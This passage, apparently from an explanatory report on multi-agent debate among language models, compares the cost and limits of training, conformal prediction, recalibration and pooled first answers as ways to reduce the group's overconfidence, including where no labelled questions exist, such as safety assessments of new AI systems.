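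Training requires the most resources upfront. The experiments in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* took about 1,500 hours of computing on specialized chips, and training also requires access to the model's weights, which developers don't have for most commercial models. Conformal prediction and combining reports need only a few hundred labelled questions and almost no computing beyond the debate itself.

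A developer with a few hundred labelled questions should probably start by recalibrating the group's final confidence, since that removed most of the overconfidence in Elahi and colleagues' tests. Recalibration can't help the group tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and the developer has to redo it when the questions change. Shrinking forecasts toward a base rate has the same limitation.

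Some of the most important uses have no set of similar questions with known answers. A company assessing whether a new AI system is safe to release doesn't have several hundred similar systems whose outcomes it already knows. It can still pool the models' separate first answers and send cases below a fixed confidence cut-off to a person, but it can't measure how often the group is wrong when its confidence is 95%.
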